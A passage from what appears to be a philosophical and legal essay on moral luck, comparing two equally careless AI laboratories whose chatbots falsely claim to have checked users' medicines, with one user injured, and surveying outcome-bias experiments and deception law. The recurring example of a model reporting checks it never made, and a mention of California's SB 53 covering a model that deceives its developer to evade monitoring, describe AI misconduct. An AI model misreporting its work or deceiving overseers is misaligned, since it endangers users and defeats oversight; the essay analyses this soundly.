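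This creates a practical problem, because dozens of engineers, testers and executives may owe the woman an answer. She can't question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener thinks taking responsibility can solve this. Critics of Enoch's power object that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it, but on Kiener's account the responsibility already exists, and whoever steps forward permits others to direct their demands to that person. A company could step forward for its staff.

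### When the developer was negligent

Goetze and Kiener both designed their arguments for developers who did nothing wrong. Both laboratories in this case were negligent, which makes the duties easier to defend. If a careful driver owes the parents an answer, a driver who neglected his brakes owes them at least that much.

Fault also changes what the answer can be. A careful driver can truthfully say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Baum and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of someone who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. If she gives it sensible instructions and regularly reviews what it does, she owes an answer for any harm but needn't be to blame. If she writes careless instructions or skips the reviews, she is responsible for her fault in the ordinary way. She may try to justify her conduct by showing that it wasn't faulty,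 or excuse it by showing that it would be unfair to blame her for the fault. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

Neither laboratory has a justification or an excuse, so both are open to blame whether or not anyone asks them to answer for what they did. The unlucky laboratory must therefore take responsibility, as Goetze concludes developers must, but it is also blameworthy, contrary to the rest of Goetze's conclusion. A company in its position could misuse that conclusion by announcing that it takes full responsibility while implying that nobody did anything wrong.

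### What each laboratory owes

| Duty | Unlucky laboratory | Lucky laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the victim what happened and why | Yes | No victim |
| Apologise for the injury | Yes | No injury |
| Repair the harm as far as possible | Yes | No injury |
| Compensate for what it can't repair | Yes | No injury |
| Correct its training, testing and release decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Warn users | Yes | Yes |

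The unlucky laboratory should tell the woman that the model never checked her medicines and that it often claimed to have made checks it hadn't. It should also tell her which tests the laboratory skipped. A technical account of how training produced the fault wouldn't be enough, because an answer in Kiener's sense includes the laboratory's reasons for releasing the model in that condition. If it released the model then to launch before a competitor, it should tell her that.

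A laboratory whose model injured someone by deceiving them should apologise for both its carelessness and the injury. A laboratory that was lucky enough to injure no one could reasonably apologise for its carelessness too, since its model also misled people, but it has no injury to apologise for.

Repair might mean paying for treatment or helping her doctors work out what she took and when. Compensation covers what treatment can't restore, such as lost earnings, and a court may order it whatever the company thinks it owes. These debts depend on the damage, not on the fault. Suppose the woman loses 20,000 dollars in one version of the story and 2 million in another, in which she had an undiagnosed kidney condition. The laboratory was equally careless in both, but it owes a hundred times as much in the second. It would be strange to call it a hundred times as blameworthy, or to excuse it from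 paying the extra because it had been no more careless.

If the laboratory doesn't pay, the woman bears a loss she did nothing to bring on herself. The unlucky laboratory can complain that luck decided who pays, since its competitor took the same risk and paid nothing. That complaint is a reason for careless companies to share the cost among themselves, but not a reason to leave it with her.

Both laboratories have to correct their practice and warn their users, because both models are as dangerous the day after the injury as they were the day before. If each laboratory's expected harm is one serious injury a year, a three-month delay in warning users leads to a quarter of an injury on average at either one. When the lucky laboratory reads about its competitor's victim, it is in the position of Wolf's second driver. He already had a duty to check his brakes, and once he hears about the other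 driver's accident, he has no excuse left for putting it off.

The Therac-25 case shows what can happen when nobody learns from early injuries. This computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate follow-up on accident reports.

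The unlucky laboratory can also fail in duties that its competitor never acquires. If it refuses to speak to the woman or hides its test records, it deserves blame for that as well as for the carelessness it shares with its competitor. Kiener quotes a similar point from Piovarchy, that we can blame even a faultless driver if he treats the child's death as simply unlucky and rejects any new duties. People may think worse of companies whose products have hurt someone partly because some of those companies go on to treat their victims badly. But then the extra blame is for what the company chose to do after the injury.

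### Feeling worse without being worse

Michael Moore's argument from guilt is also an objection to this view. He and the philosopher Darren Domsky object that greater self-reproach makes sense only if the person deserves more blame. If the engineer at the unlucky laboratory should reproach herself more than her counterpart does, she is more to blame.

Cases without fault suggest a reply, which is that a person can properly feel worse about what she has done without being more to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom kills a dog that runs in front of the car. We might expect the two drivers to react differently, although neither seems to deserve a worse assessment. If a blameless driver who kills a child can properly feel terrible, a slightly negligent one can properly feel terrible and slightly guilty. He will feel far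 more distress, though not necessarily far more guilt, than an equally negligent driver who got home safely.

Moore could answer that this separates the negligent driver's deep regret about the death too sharply from his mild guilt about the brakes. The driver feels guilty about the death itself, because he caused it by neglecting his brakes. Defenders of equal blame should accept this description. In Zimmerman's terms, the death gives the driver something more terrible to feel guilty about and widens the scope of his blame without raising its degree.

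Wolf's own reply is weaker. She says the first driver should initially feel so bad that other people have to stop him from judging himself too harshly. She seems to be recommending a mistake, since a judgment that is too harsh is false. Voyiakis suggests a way to avoid this, similar to Enoch and Marmor's point about drivers who can't be sure how careless they were. It is reasonable for a driver to be very suspicious of himself until the facts are known, because if he cleared himself quickly, he would be less likely to examine what he did. After that, some relief is appropriate. In the two-laboratory case the facts are already known, so the engineer has no reason to judge herself more harshly than her counterpart judges herself, though she may still feel worse.

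The duties in the table don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The company owes the woman an explanation and money whatever its engineers feel. Moore can accept all of these duties, so they don't prove him wrong about blame. They do weaken his case, because someone who is sure that the injury must make a moral difference can now point to a difference other than blame.

### Can a company be sorry?

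A company does not have nightmares about the harm it causes, and its apology may come from its press office on the advice of its lawyers, so it can be hard to see how the apology could express regret.

Williams proposed asking whether the driver would still be uneasy if he knew that an insurance policy had already paid the victim. If he wouldn't, his willingness to pay was what Williams called external, a matter of fairness that needn't involve agent-regret. Most companies' willingness to pay an injured customer is presumably external in this sense. If the duties that follow harm depended on a capacity for agent-regret, companies wouldn't have them.

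This is a real difficulty for Wolf's account, since a company has no psychic health to protect. It is less serious for Kiener's, which doesn't require feelings. His account asks for acknowledgement, reasons and assurances, and a company can give all three. Its reasons for releasing its model are recorded in minutes and emails, which it can disclose. Still, the extension to companies needs more argument than it has received. Baum and colleagues say that their analysis would need further work to cover cases where an institution rather than a person oversees an AI system.

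The people inside a company can feel regret. Goetze gives the example of an employee who had no direct part in environmental damage that her employer caused, but who apologises for it and explains how the company's internal processes contributed. By the same reasoning, the engineer who approved the inadequate tests has more reason to apologise than someone who joined the laboratory last week. But an employee's apology can't replace the company's, because she usually has no authority to release its records or promise compensation.

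Companies usually offer only sympathy in their public statements. OpenAI called Bowen Wan's case heartbreaking, which any bystander could have said. Sympathy may be all it owes, since her parents' allegations are unproven. If Meta's chatbot contributed to Thongbue Wongbandue's death, by Kiener's standard Meta owed the family an answer whether or not it was at fault, and declining to comment to the press did not give them one.

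Voyiakis notes that an apology is sometimes useful because it can mean either that you are sorry something happened or that you are sorry for having done it. Between friends, this ambiguity can defuse a quarrel. A company can use it to sound responsible without admitting anything. Taking responsibility can even keep people from learning the truth. Voyiakis imagines a lorry driver who accepts responsibility so readily that everyone treats the matter as closed. A laboratory could close the matter in the same way with a quick apology and a confidential settlement. The woman would have her money, but the laboratory's other users would not learn that its model reports checks it hasn't made.

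People can therefore judge a laboratory's apology without knowing whether anyone there feels regret. They can check whether it names the tests the laboratory skipped, whether the laboratory has paid, whether outsiders can see the records and whether the next model still makes the same false claims. An insincere laboratory could do all of this to protect its reputation. The injured woman might reasonably resent the insincerity, but she would have received almost everything the laboratory owed her.

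## What experiments show about outcomes and blame

The unlucky laboratory can owe its victim a great deal without being more to blame than its competitor. Many people still blame it more. Michael Moore takes reactions like this as evidence that harm adds to blame. Defenders of equal blame have to explain them some other way, and they usually say that people mistake harm for a sign of greater carelessness. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to find out how common the reaction is and what causes it.

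### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcomes affect people's judgment even when morality isn't at issue. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about someone's medical decision or gamble and learned how it turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

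Enoch's comparison with the basketball coach assumes that people judge her choice of shooter by the odds, but these studies suggest that they often don't. The finding also helps Enoch, though, because few people would say on reflection that winning makes a foolish bet wise. If results distort judgments about bets, they may distort judgments about blame too.

Part of the explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely to happen. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported experiments in which telling people how an event turned out raised their estimates of how likely that outcome had been. People were largely unaware of this effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

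In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, researchers tried to confirm an earlier finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems, especially when the victim is identified. Their main test, which they had specified in advance, did not confirm it.

### Two mothers and two toymakers

Philosophers usually present moral luck by comparing two people, but most experiments have shown each participant only one. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), the philosophers Kneer and Machery tested both arrangements with a story much like Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. Anna and Beth each fill a bath, tell a two-year-old son to wait beside it and leave the room for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, but Beth finds hers still standing where she left him.

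In one experiment, 196 people in the United States read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both. Participants rated each mother they read about on seven-point scales. The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What participants rated | Effect when they read one story | Effect when they read both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers alike |
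|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was to leave | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant. When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that the two deserved equal punishment.

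A second story is closer to the situation of an AI company. A toymaker switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead, assumes the problem is over and doesn't test the paint. In one version the paint contains lead and three children die, and in the other it contains none. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% rated the two toymakers as equally blameworthy. The lucky toymaker resembles a laboratory whose careless training happened to produce an honest model.

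Kneer and Machery conclude that there is hardly a puzzle about luck in results, because few people share the intuition that philosophers attribute to them. But the wording of their questions leaves room for doubt. They asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone". Someone could give both mothers the same rating for that and still think that Anna is also to blame for a death, and therefore more to blame overall.

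They also asked a general question that avoids this problem. In it, two people do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, but by chance only one of their actions has a very bad outcome. Of those who had just rated the toymakers, 83% agreed that both people were equally blameworthy. In a separate sample of 121 people who had not read any stories, about three quarters agreed.

Earlier research had found a gap between what people say about moral luck and how they assign punishment. In two studies by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues, 85% and 63% of participants rejected moral luck when asked about it in general terms. According to Nautilus, the same team told people about a man who throws a brick from a bridge onto a freeway without being able to see where it will land. Participants recommended harsher punishment if the brick hurt somebody, but became more lenient after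 imagining how nobody might have been hurt.

Kneer and Machery found a much smaller gap for blame. More than three quarters of their participants rated the toymakers as equally blameworthy and also endorsed the general principle. About half were inconsistent about punishment, which may account for much of the difference between the two teams' findings. Kneer and Machery also object that Lench's questionnaire mixed at least four kinds of moral judgment, so it is unclear which kinds people were rejecting.

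### Why results affect punishment more than blame

In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that people make moral judgments by two processes. In his account, people judge how wrong an action is mainly by what the person believed and wanted, but when they decide how much to blame and punish her, they also consider the harm she caused.

Kneer and Machery's results support this division for wrongness and punishment, but their participants judged blameworthiness much as they judged wrongness. The disagreement with Cushman may come from wording, since Cushman asked about "blame" and they asked how "blameworthy" someone was. They also mention unpublished findings that answers about "blame" depend more on outcomes. A person might therefore want the unlucky laboratory to receive more blame and still agree that both laboratories deserve the same.

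In the experiments in *They should have known better*, participants (341 in the second study) judged a driver whose negligence and luck varied. Most recommended heavy punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. The outcome had a relatively small effect on blame. If people judge companies in the same way, a careless laboratory whose model happened to cause little harm would probably escape heavy punishment, even if the public knew how careless it had been.

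### How an injury makes someone look careless

To find out why people judge Anna more harshly when they read only her story, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one story each and asked about the mother's state of mind and the risk. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about the uneventful bath. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have realised the danger. But participants did not think Anna knew more about the danger than Beth did.

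A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, suggested that the death made an accident seem more probable, which made Anna seem more negligent, which in turn made her conduct seem more wrong. In the toymaker experiment, the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame once the analysis controlled for perceived probability and negligence, but it still had a direct effect on judgments about punishment. Mediation analysis relies partly on correlations between people's answers, so it supports this causal order but doesn't prove it.

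Nobes, Panagiotaki and their colleagues reached a similar result with 300 participants and a different story. In it, someone armed with a bat or a gun unintentionally kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. The weapon and the victim's identity had only slight effects on ratings of punishment, blame and wrongness. The ratings varied substantially with how negligent participants thought the killer had been.

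Kneer and Machery think that people who read about the drowning overestimate the risk because of hindsight bias. But an accident can also be legitimate evidence that a situation was dangerous, so the gap between 59% and 47% doesn't by itself show an error. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 37% or 70%. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should put it at 59% on learning of a drowning and 48% on learning that nothing happened, which almost exactly matches participants' averages. If the gap disappears when participants see both stories, that doesn't prove they were biased either, because a rational reader who knows that two situations were identical should give them the same risk.

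Fischhoff's participants did misjudge what they would have known without being told the outcome. Which explanation is right makes little difference for the two laboratories. On either one, people blame the unlucky agent more because they think she was more careless, but the two laboratories were equally careless.

### Ways to reduce hindsight bias

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested remedies in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood barriers on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

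Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely. They were also less willing to say that the farmer had good reasons to expect a dry year, although her reasons were the same in both versions. Their judgment of her reasons is harder to defend as legitimate inference, because they knew everything the story said about those reasons.

The table shows how far the outcome affected ratings of the farmer under different conditions, again as Cohen's d.

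| What participants read or did | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one outcome | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which had happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared two farmers with different outcomes | 0.49 | 0.63 |

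Asking for an early estimate helped least. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled these results with those from a second story, about a speeding driver, the early estimate didn't significantly reduce the outcome's effect on blame, but considering both endings and hearing from an expert each did. Once people had the expert's figure, the outcome no longer significantly affected how probable the flood seemed or how negligent the farmer seemed.

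People who had read the expert's figure still blamed the unlucky farmer somewhat more. A belief that this farmer ran a bigger risk can't easily explain the difference, since participants no longer rated the risks differently. Kneer and Skoczeń accept that outcomes have a small direct effect on blame, at least when people read one story at a time. When participants compared two people side by side, about a quarter, averaged over both stories, also blamed the unlucky one more. Moore's view therefore has some support among ordinary people, though much less than philosophers have tended to assume.

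### When a company or a machine does the harm

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment closer to the case of AI laboratories. Each of 513 people read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or an AI robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

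Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, which suggests that experiments about individuals can help us understand how people judge companies. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. Causing harm significantly increased blame when the company or the employee didn't know, but made no significant difference when they did. The two laboratories fall somewhere between these two cases, because they gave the risk some weight but too little.

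When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the person or the company. It even received less than a robot that made the same decision and harmed nobody, though the evidence for this was weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer prefer the explanation that people who learn of a serious harm look for a human being to hold responsible.

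If that is right, an injury could shift blame from an AI model to the laboratory that made it. But Stuart and Kneer didn't ask how much blame the robot's maker deserved, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also varied what the robot knew, but blame for a careless release depends on what the laboratory knew or should have found out. To test this directly, researchers could describe two companies that had tested their models equally little, vary whether a false answer injures a user, and ask participants how blameworthy each company is. Some participants would need to read about one company and others about both.

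### One injury in the news

A newspaper reader who learns that a chatbot's false assurance injured someone doesn't usually see a matching story about an equally careless company whose users were unharmed. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that most everyday judgments similarly concern a single case in which harm has already occurred. In their experiments, outcomes affected blame most under this condition. They also cite French and German studies in which the severity of an outcome affected even legal experts' judgments of intention or knowledge.

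The gap in blame between two real laboratories is probably wider than the one in the experiments, because participants at least heard about the lucky person. Those who read only about Beth, whose carelessness hurt nobody, rated leaving her son 5.2 out of 7 for wrongness, not far below the 6.0 that others gave Anna. The psychologist Liane Young and colleagues found something similar in a case where a father left his child beside a bath. According to Nautilus, people blamed him more if he was wrong to trust that the boy would stay put, even if the boy was unharmed and usually did as he was told.

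If people judge companies as they judged Beth, a laboratory whose deceptive model happens to cause no harm escapes blame mostly because nobody reports what the model did. Publishing how often the model falsely claims to have made checks would probably do more to even out the blame than warning readers about hindsight bias.

Journalists and regulators could still apply Kneer and Skoczeń's findings by reporting an estimate of the risk alongside the injury, or by describing what would have happened if the user had ignored the false answer. But the source of the estimate matters, because a laboratory that underestimates the risk could receive less blame as a result. Over half of those who read the expert's figure still put the risk above 5%, yet the figure changed their judgments of negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore want courts to rely on scientific consensus rather than on what a single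 judge finds acceptable.

### Whose judgments to trust

These experiments show how people judge, but not whether they judge correctly. A large majority could be wrong about moral luck, and the minority who blame Anna more could be right.

The findings still weaken Moore's argument, which starts from ordinary reactions. If people mostly react more harshly because they think the unlucky person was more careless, their reactions are poor evidence that harm itself adds to blame. But Moore relies most on the guilt people feel about harm they have caused themselves, and Kneer and his colleagues asked participants to judge strangers. An engineer might blame two other companies equally when only one company's model harmed a user, and still feel much guiltier if her own laboratory's model harmed someone than if it hadn't.

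Defenders of equal blame also have to show that comparing two cases improves people's judgments rather than just changing them. Comparison lets people notice that only luck separates the two mothers, which is a good reason to trust the judgments they then make. But two matched stories may also lead people to think the researcher expects matching answers, and Kneer and Machery always presented the unlucky mother first. Someone who thinks the child's drowning should affect the verdict could say that the comparison draws attention away from it.

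Most participants in research on moral luck have been Westerners, as Kneer and Machery acknowledge. They cite a study of small-scale societies that found wide variation in how much people's moral judgments depend on intentions. If people in some societies compared the two laboratories and blamed the unlucky one more, further surveys could measure the disagreement but not resolve it.

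## Deception that harms no one, in ethics and in law

The lucky laboratory's model misled its users as often as its competitor's did, even if nobody reports it. If a company can wrong people by misleading them even when no harm results, the lucky laboratory has wronged its users too.

In the earlier example of a laboratory with a million users, about a thousand people a year get a false assurance about something dangerous. Ten act on it, each with a one in a hundred chance of serious injury. At the unlucky laboratory, one of the ten was the woman who took the two medicines. At the lucky laboratory, none of the ten was injured, and the other 990 did not act on the assurance.

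### What is wrong with misleading someone

Some philosophers think that misleading people is wrong because of the harm it does. On that view, the lucky laboratory did its users little wrong. A few may have skipped a call to a pharmacist, but in many cases the medicines were safe, so the model's answer was right even though it had never checked. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that any departure from the truth, even an unintentional one, also does a wider harm by making people's word a little less trustworthy in general. This applies to a careless developer as well as to a liar. If chatbots often claim to have made checks they haven't made, everyone has less reason to trust such claims. But the loss of trust from one false answer is tiny, and both laboratories cause the same loss, so the woman's injury still accounts for almost all the harm.

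Philosophers in Kant's tradition care more about what deception does to a person's own judgment. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan uses the lender for a purpose the lender can't agree to. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains that he can't agree because the trick works only while he doesn't know about it. The borrower uses him even if he can afford the loss. The charge of using someone is strongest against a person who plans a deception, and neither laboratory planned one.

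The central thought applies even if no one planned the deception. Each of the ten people who acted was trying to make up her own mind, and the model gave her a reason that did not exist. Had she known that it hadn't looked anything up, she might have called a pharmacist. A misprinted timetable also gives people reasons that don't exist, yet few people think that every misprint wrongs its readers. The difference here is that the laboratories were at fault, because reasonable care would have prevented much of the interference with these people's decisions and neither company took it.

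Other philosophers think that deception is wrong because it abuses trust. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that a liar breaks faith with her listener, who has a right to expect that she believes what she asserts. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI model is not a moral agent, a model can't break faith in this sense. The company can, because it invited people to bring their questions to the model. People also trust others to be careful as well as honest. If a childminder leaves the gate open, she has let the parents down, even if the child never wanders out. So the trust account fits a careless developer better than the Kantian account does.

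Both laboratories might reply that they printed warnings that answers may contain mistakes. But users can't tell from such a warning that the model reports work it hasn't done, and someone who reads "I have checked" has reason to think that this answer is one of the reliable ones.

It may still seem odd that a person could suffer a wrong and be no worse off. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who slips into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on sheets he has brought, and leaves no trace. He has damaged nothing, yet most people think he has wronged you. He entered on purpose, but trespass law imposes liability even on people who took every reasonable precaution to stay off someone else's land, as Herstein notes in *Legal Luck*. The comparison with deception has limits, because land has a boundary and nobody has an equally clear right to be free of false beliefs.

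### A risk that came to nothing

The lucky laboratory also put its users in danger. The philosopher David McCarthy claims that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. Taken literally, this would make every driver a wrongdoer. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, suggest counting a risk as imposed only if somebody behaved carelessly, which would keep the claim close to existing law. On this view, a careful laboratory whose model still makes rare errors violates nobody's right, while both laboratories in this case violate the rights of all their users.

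Philosophers disagree about what such a right protects. Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to a risk is a harm separate from any injury that may follow, because people have a legitimate interest in not being in danger. The obvious objection is that someone who is unknowingly exposed to a risk and suffers no injury seems to live exactly the life she would have lived anyway.

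John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), appeals to autonomy instead. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap on a path. Someone who happens to take another path isn't hurt, but she had fewer acceptable options than she should have had, since one path was unsafe. The comparison fits the laboratories well, because a user of either model thought she could safely act on its answer, and the false claim to have checked hid the risk from her.

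In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Thomas Rowe doubts that it can, because a risk need not interfere with a person's interests the way harm does. If a risk is only the likelihood of injury on the available evidence, it is a fact about the evidence, and it is hard to see how such a fact could make someone's life go worse. Oberdiek faces a similar difficulty with the unused path, since a critic can ask what the walker lost if she was never going to take it.

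Rowe's objection is a good reason not to call the lucky laboratory's users victims of harm. But the laboratory may still have wronged them, since Ripstein's intruder wrongs people without harming them. The size of the risk matters too. The average risk across a million users is one in ten million, which hardly anyone would resent. For the ten people who acted on a false answer, the risk was one in a hundred. If they learned of it, they could reasonably be angry with the laboratory, even though they are well.

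### How much of the gap remains

The number of people whom each laboratory has wronged depends on what counts as wronging them:

| What wrongs a person | Lucky laboratory | Unlucky laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 0 | 1 |
| Acting on a check that never took place | about 10 | about 10 |
| A false assurance from a company she trusted | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| A risk that reasonable care would have removed | up to 1 million | up to 1 million |

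Only the top row separates the two companies. Anyone who accepts one of the lower rows must accept that the lucky laboratory did something to someone, and that the two companies committed mostly the same wrongs.

For someone who thinks harm adds to blame, counting the harmless wrongs makes the gap between the laboratories smaller in proportion but not in size. In the earlier illustration of Tiffany's formula, a careless release deserved 10 units of blame and an injury added 5. If the harmless wrongs raise the figure for the release to 30, the laboratories deserve 30 and 35 units. The unlucky one is then about 17% more to blame instead of 50% more, but it still deserves five more units. A critic could say that the original 10 units were already for these wrongs, in which case the figures don't change.

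Even if the two laboratories are equally to blame, the lucky one is to blame for more than a careless decision made in its own offices. It also misled particular people, and it owes them something. The ten who took its model's advice don't know that they were in danger, and someone who took a dangerous combination of medicines without harm may well take it again. A general warning to users might not reach her. If the laboratory keeps records of conversations, it should find these people and tell them.

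The injury still distinguishes the two laboratories because it is a different kind of loss, which no number of harmless deceptions at the lucky laboratory could equal. A user who believed a false answer can correct the belief in a minute, but the injured woman can't get her health back.

### Rules that need an injury

Lawmakers have dealt with the same problem by writing some rules that apply only after an injury and others that don't wait for one.

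A negligence claim cannot succeed unless someone has been harmed. Herstein points out that the law does remove some of the luck for those who cause harm, because a defendant pays only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The unlucky laboratory would have to pay for the harm involving the medicines, but probably not for the injury to the man hit by scaffolding after he went to a closed museum. Herstein thinks philosophers exaggerate how much luck the law tolerates because they overlook limits like this one. But this limit only protects people from liability for unforeseeable harm, and those who are just as careless but harm no one still avoid liability in negligence altogether.

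The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also requires damage but not fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data if a defective product caused it, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A careful laboratory could therefore owe as much as a careless one, while a laboratory whose product happened to cause no damage would owe nothing.

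It is uncertain whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The revised directive likewise excludes pure information. The woman injured in the chatbot case would argue that her claim is about how the software works, including its reports of checks it never made, and the laboratory would argue that she had only received bad advice.

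### Rules that don't

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. Under this test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what she does about the product. The practice need not have actually misled anyone. Fair (2019), in an outline of advertising law, adds that the FTC need not prove actual injury to consumers.

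The letter does mention injury, but in an unusual sense, counting consumers as injured if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". For the FTC, then, the harm of being misled is the altered choice, which is close to the Kantian account. The woman who would have rung a pharmacist was injured in this sense, whether or not the medicines hurt her.

Several other parts of the letter fit the two laboratories. It lists practices that the agency has treated as deceptive, including failing to perform promised services and selling systematically defective products without adequate disclosure. A model that claims to have looked something up has arguably promised a service and not performed it. Printed warnings may not protect the laboratories, because the FTC thinks pro forma disclaimers may fail to cure a misleading message. But the letter is more than forty years old and was written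 with advertisements and salespeople in mind. A court would have to decide whether a sentence a model generates for one user counts as the company's own claim.

State laws are often blunter. The Arizona Consumer Fraud Act forbids deception and misrepresentation in selling or advertising merchandise "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged thereby", according to the Arizona Legislature's *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*. The Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2021, Section 714.16* (2021) contains almost the same words. A commentary called *Reliance* criticises Arizona's Court of Appeals for requiring proof that somebody relied on the misrepresentation. Even so, people can rely on a misrepresentation without being injured, and ten of the lucky laboratory's users relied on what its model told them.

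In Arizona, a company can be penalized for carelessness. The maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations; civil penalties* (2026). "Wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was of the forbidden kind, according to the version of the statute in Justia's *Violations; civil penalties* (2005). The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. A single misleading advertisement that reaches a million people could be one violation or a great many.

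The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. The distortion may be the aim or only the effect, and the company need not have intended any harm. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the ban applied to one of the two laboratories, it would apply to both, since harm was equally likely at each. But the word "purposefully" gives a developer that was only careless a good argument that the ban doesn't apply to it.

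### A safety incident in which users don't count

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly sets out four kinds of incident:

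- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or removes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, other than in a test designed to provoke this.

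Of the incidents that California's SB 53 makes reportable, only deception of the developer doesn't require anyone to get hurt. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for events such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If a model lies to its engineers to switch off its monitoring, the incident could therefore be reportable even if no one is harmed. A laboratory would not have to report a model for falsely telling a thousand members of the public that it had checked their medicines. On an ordinary reading, this is true even if one of them suffers permanent injury, because the laboratory hasn't lost control of the model.

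A large developer that breaks the reporting rules may face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) lists the same penalty for deceptive statements that the law prohibits, so a developer can break the law by making such a statement even if no incident occurs.

The table applies each rule to the two laboratories, assuming that the rule covers them and that both advertised their models as reliable.

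| Rule | Is an injury required? | Unlucky laboratory | Lucky laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Compensation for the woman | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, but not fault | Compensation, if the false answer makes the software defective | Nothing |
| FTC test for deceptive practices | No, if consumers are likely to choose differently | Order to stop | Order to stop |
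| Arizona and Iowa consumer-fraud statutes | No | Order to stop and civil penalties | Order to stop and civil penalties |
| EU AI Act ban on deceptive techniques | No, if significant harm is reasonably likely | Fine, if the deception counts as purposeful | Fine, if the deception counts as purposeful |
| California SB 53 incident reports | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |

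### Suits by families and suits by states

Litigation against OpenAI shows both approaches. Families and injured users have sued over particular harms. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions seven suits filed in California in early November 2025, which accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability. Claimants in such cases must connect one person's conversations with a particular death or injury, and Bowen Wan's parents must do the same. If her death had another cause, a wrongful-death claim fails, however careless OpenAI was.

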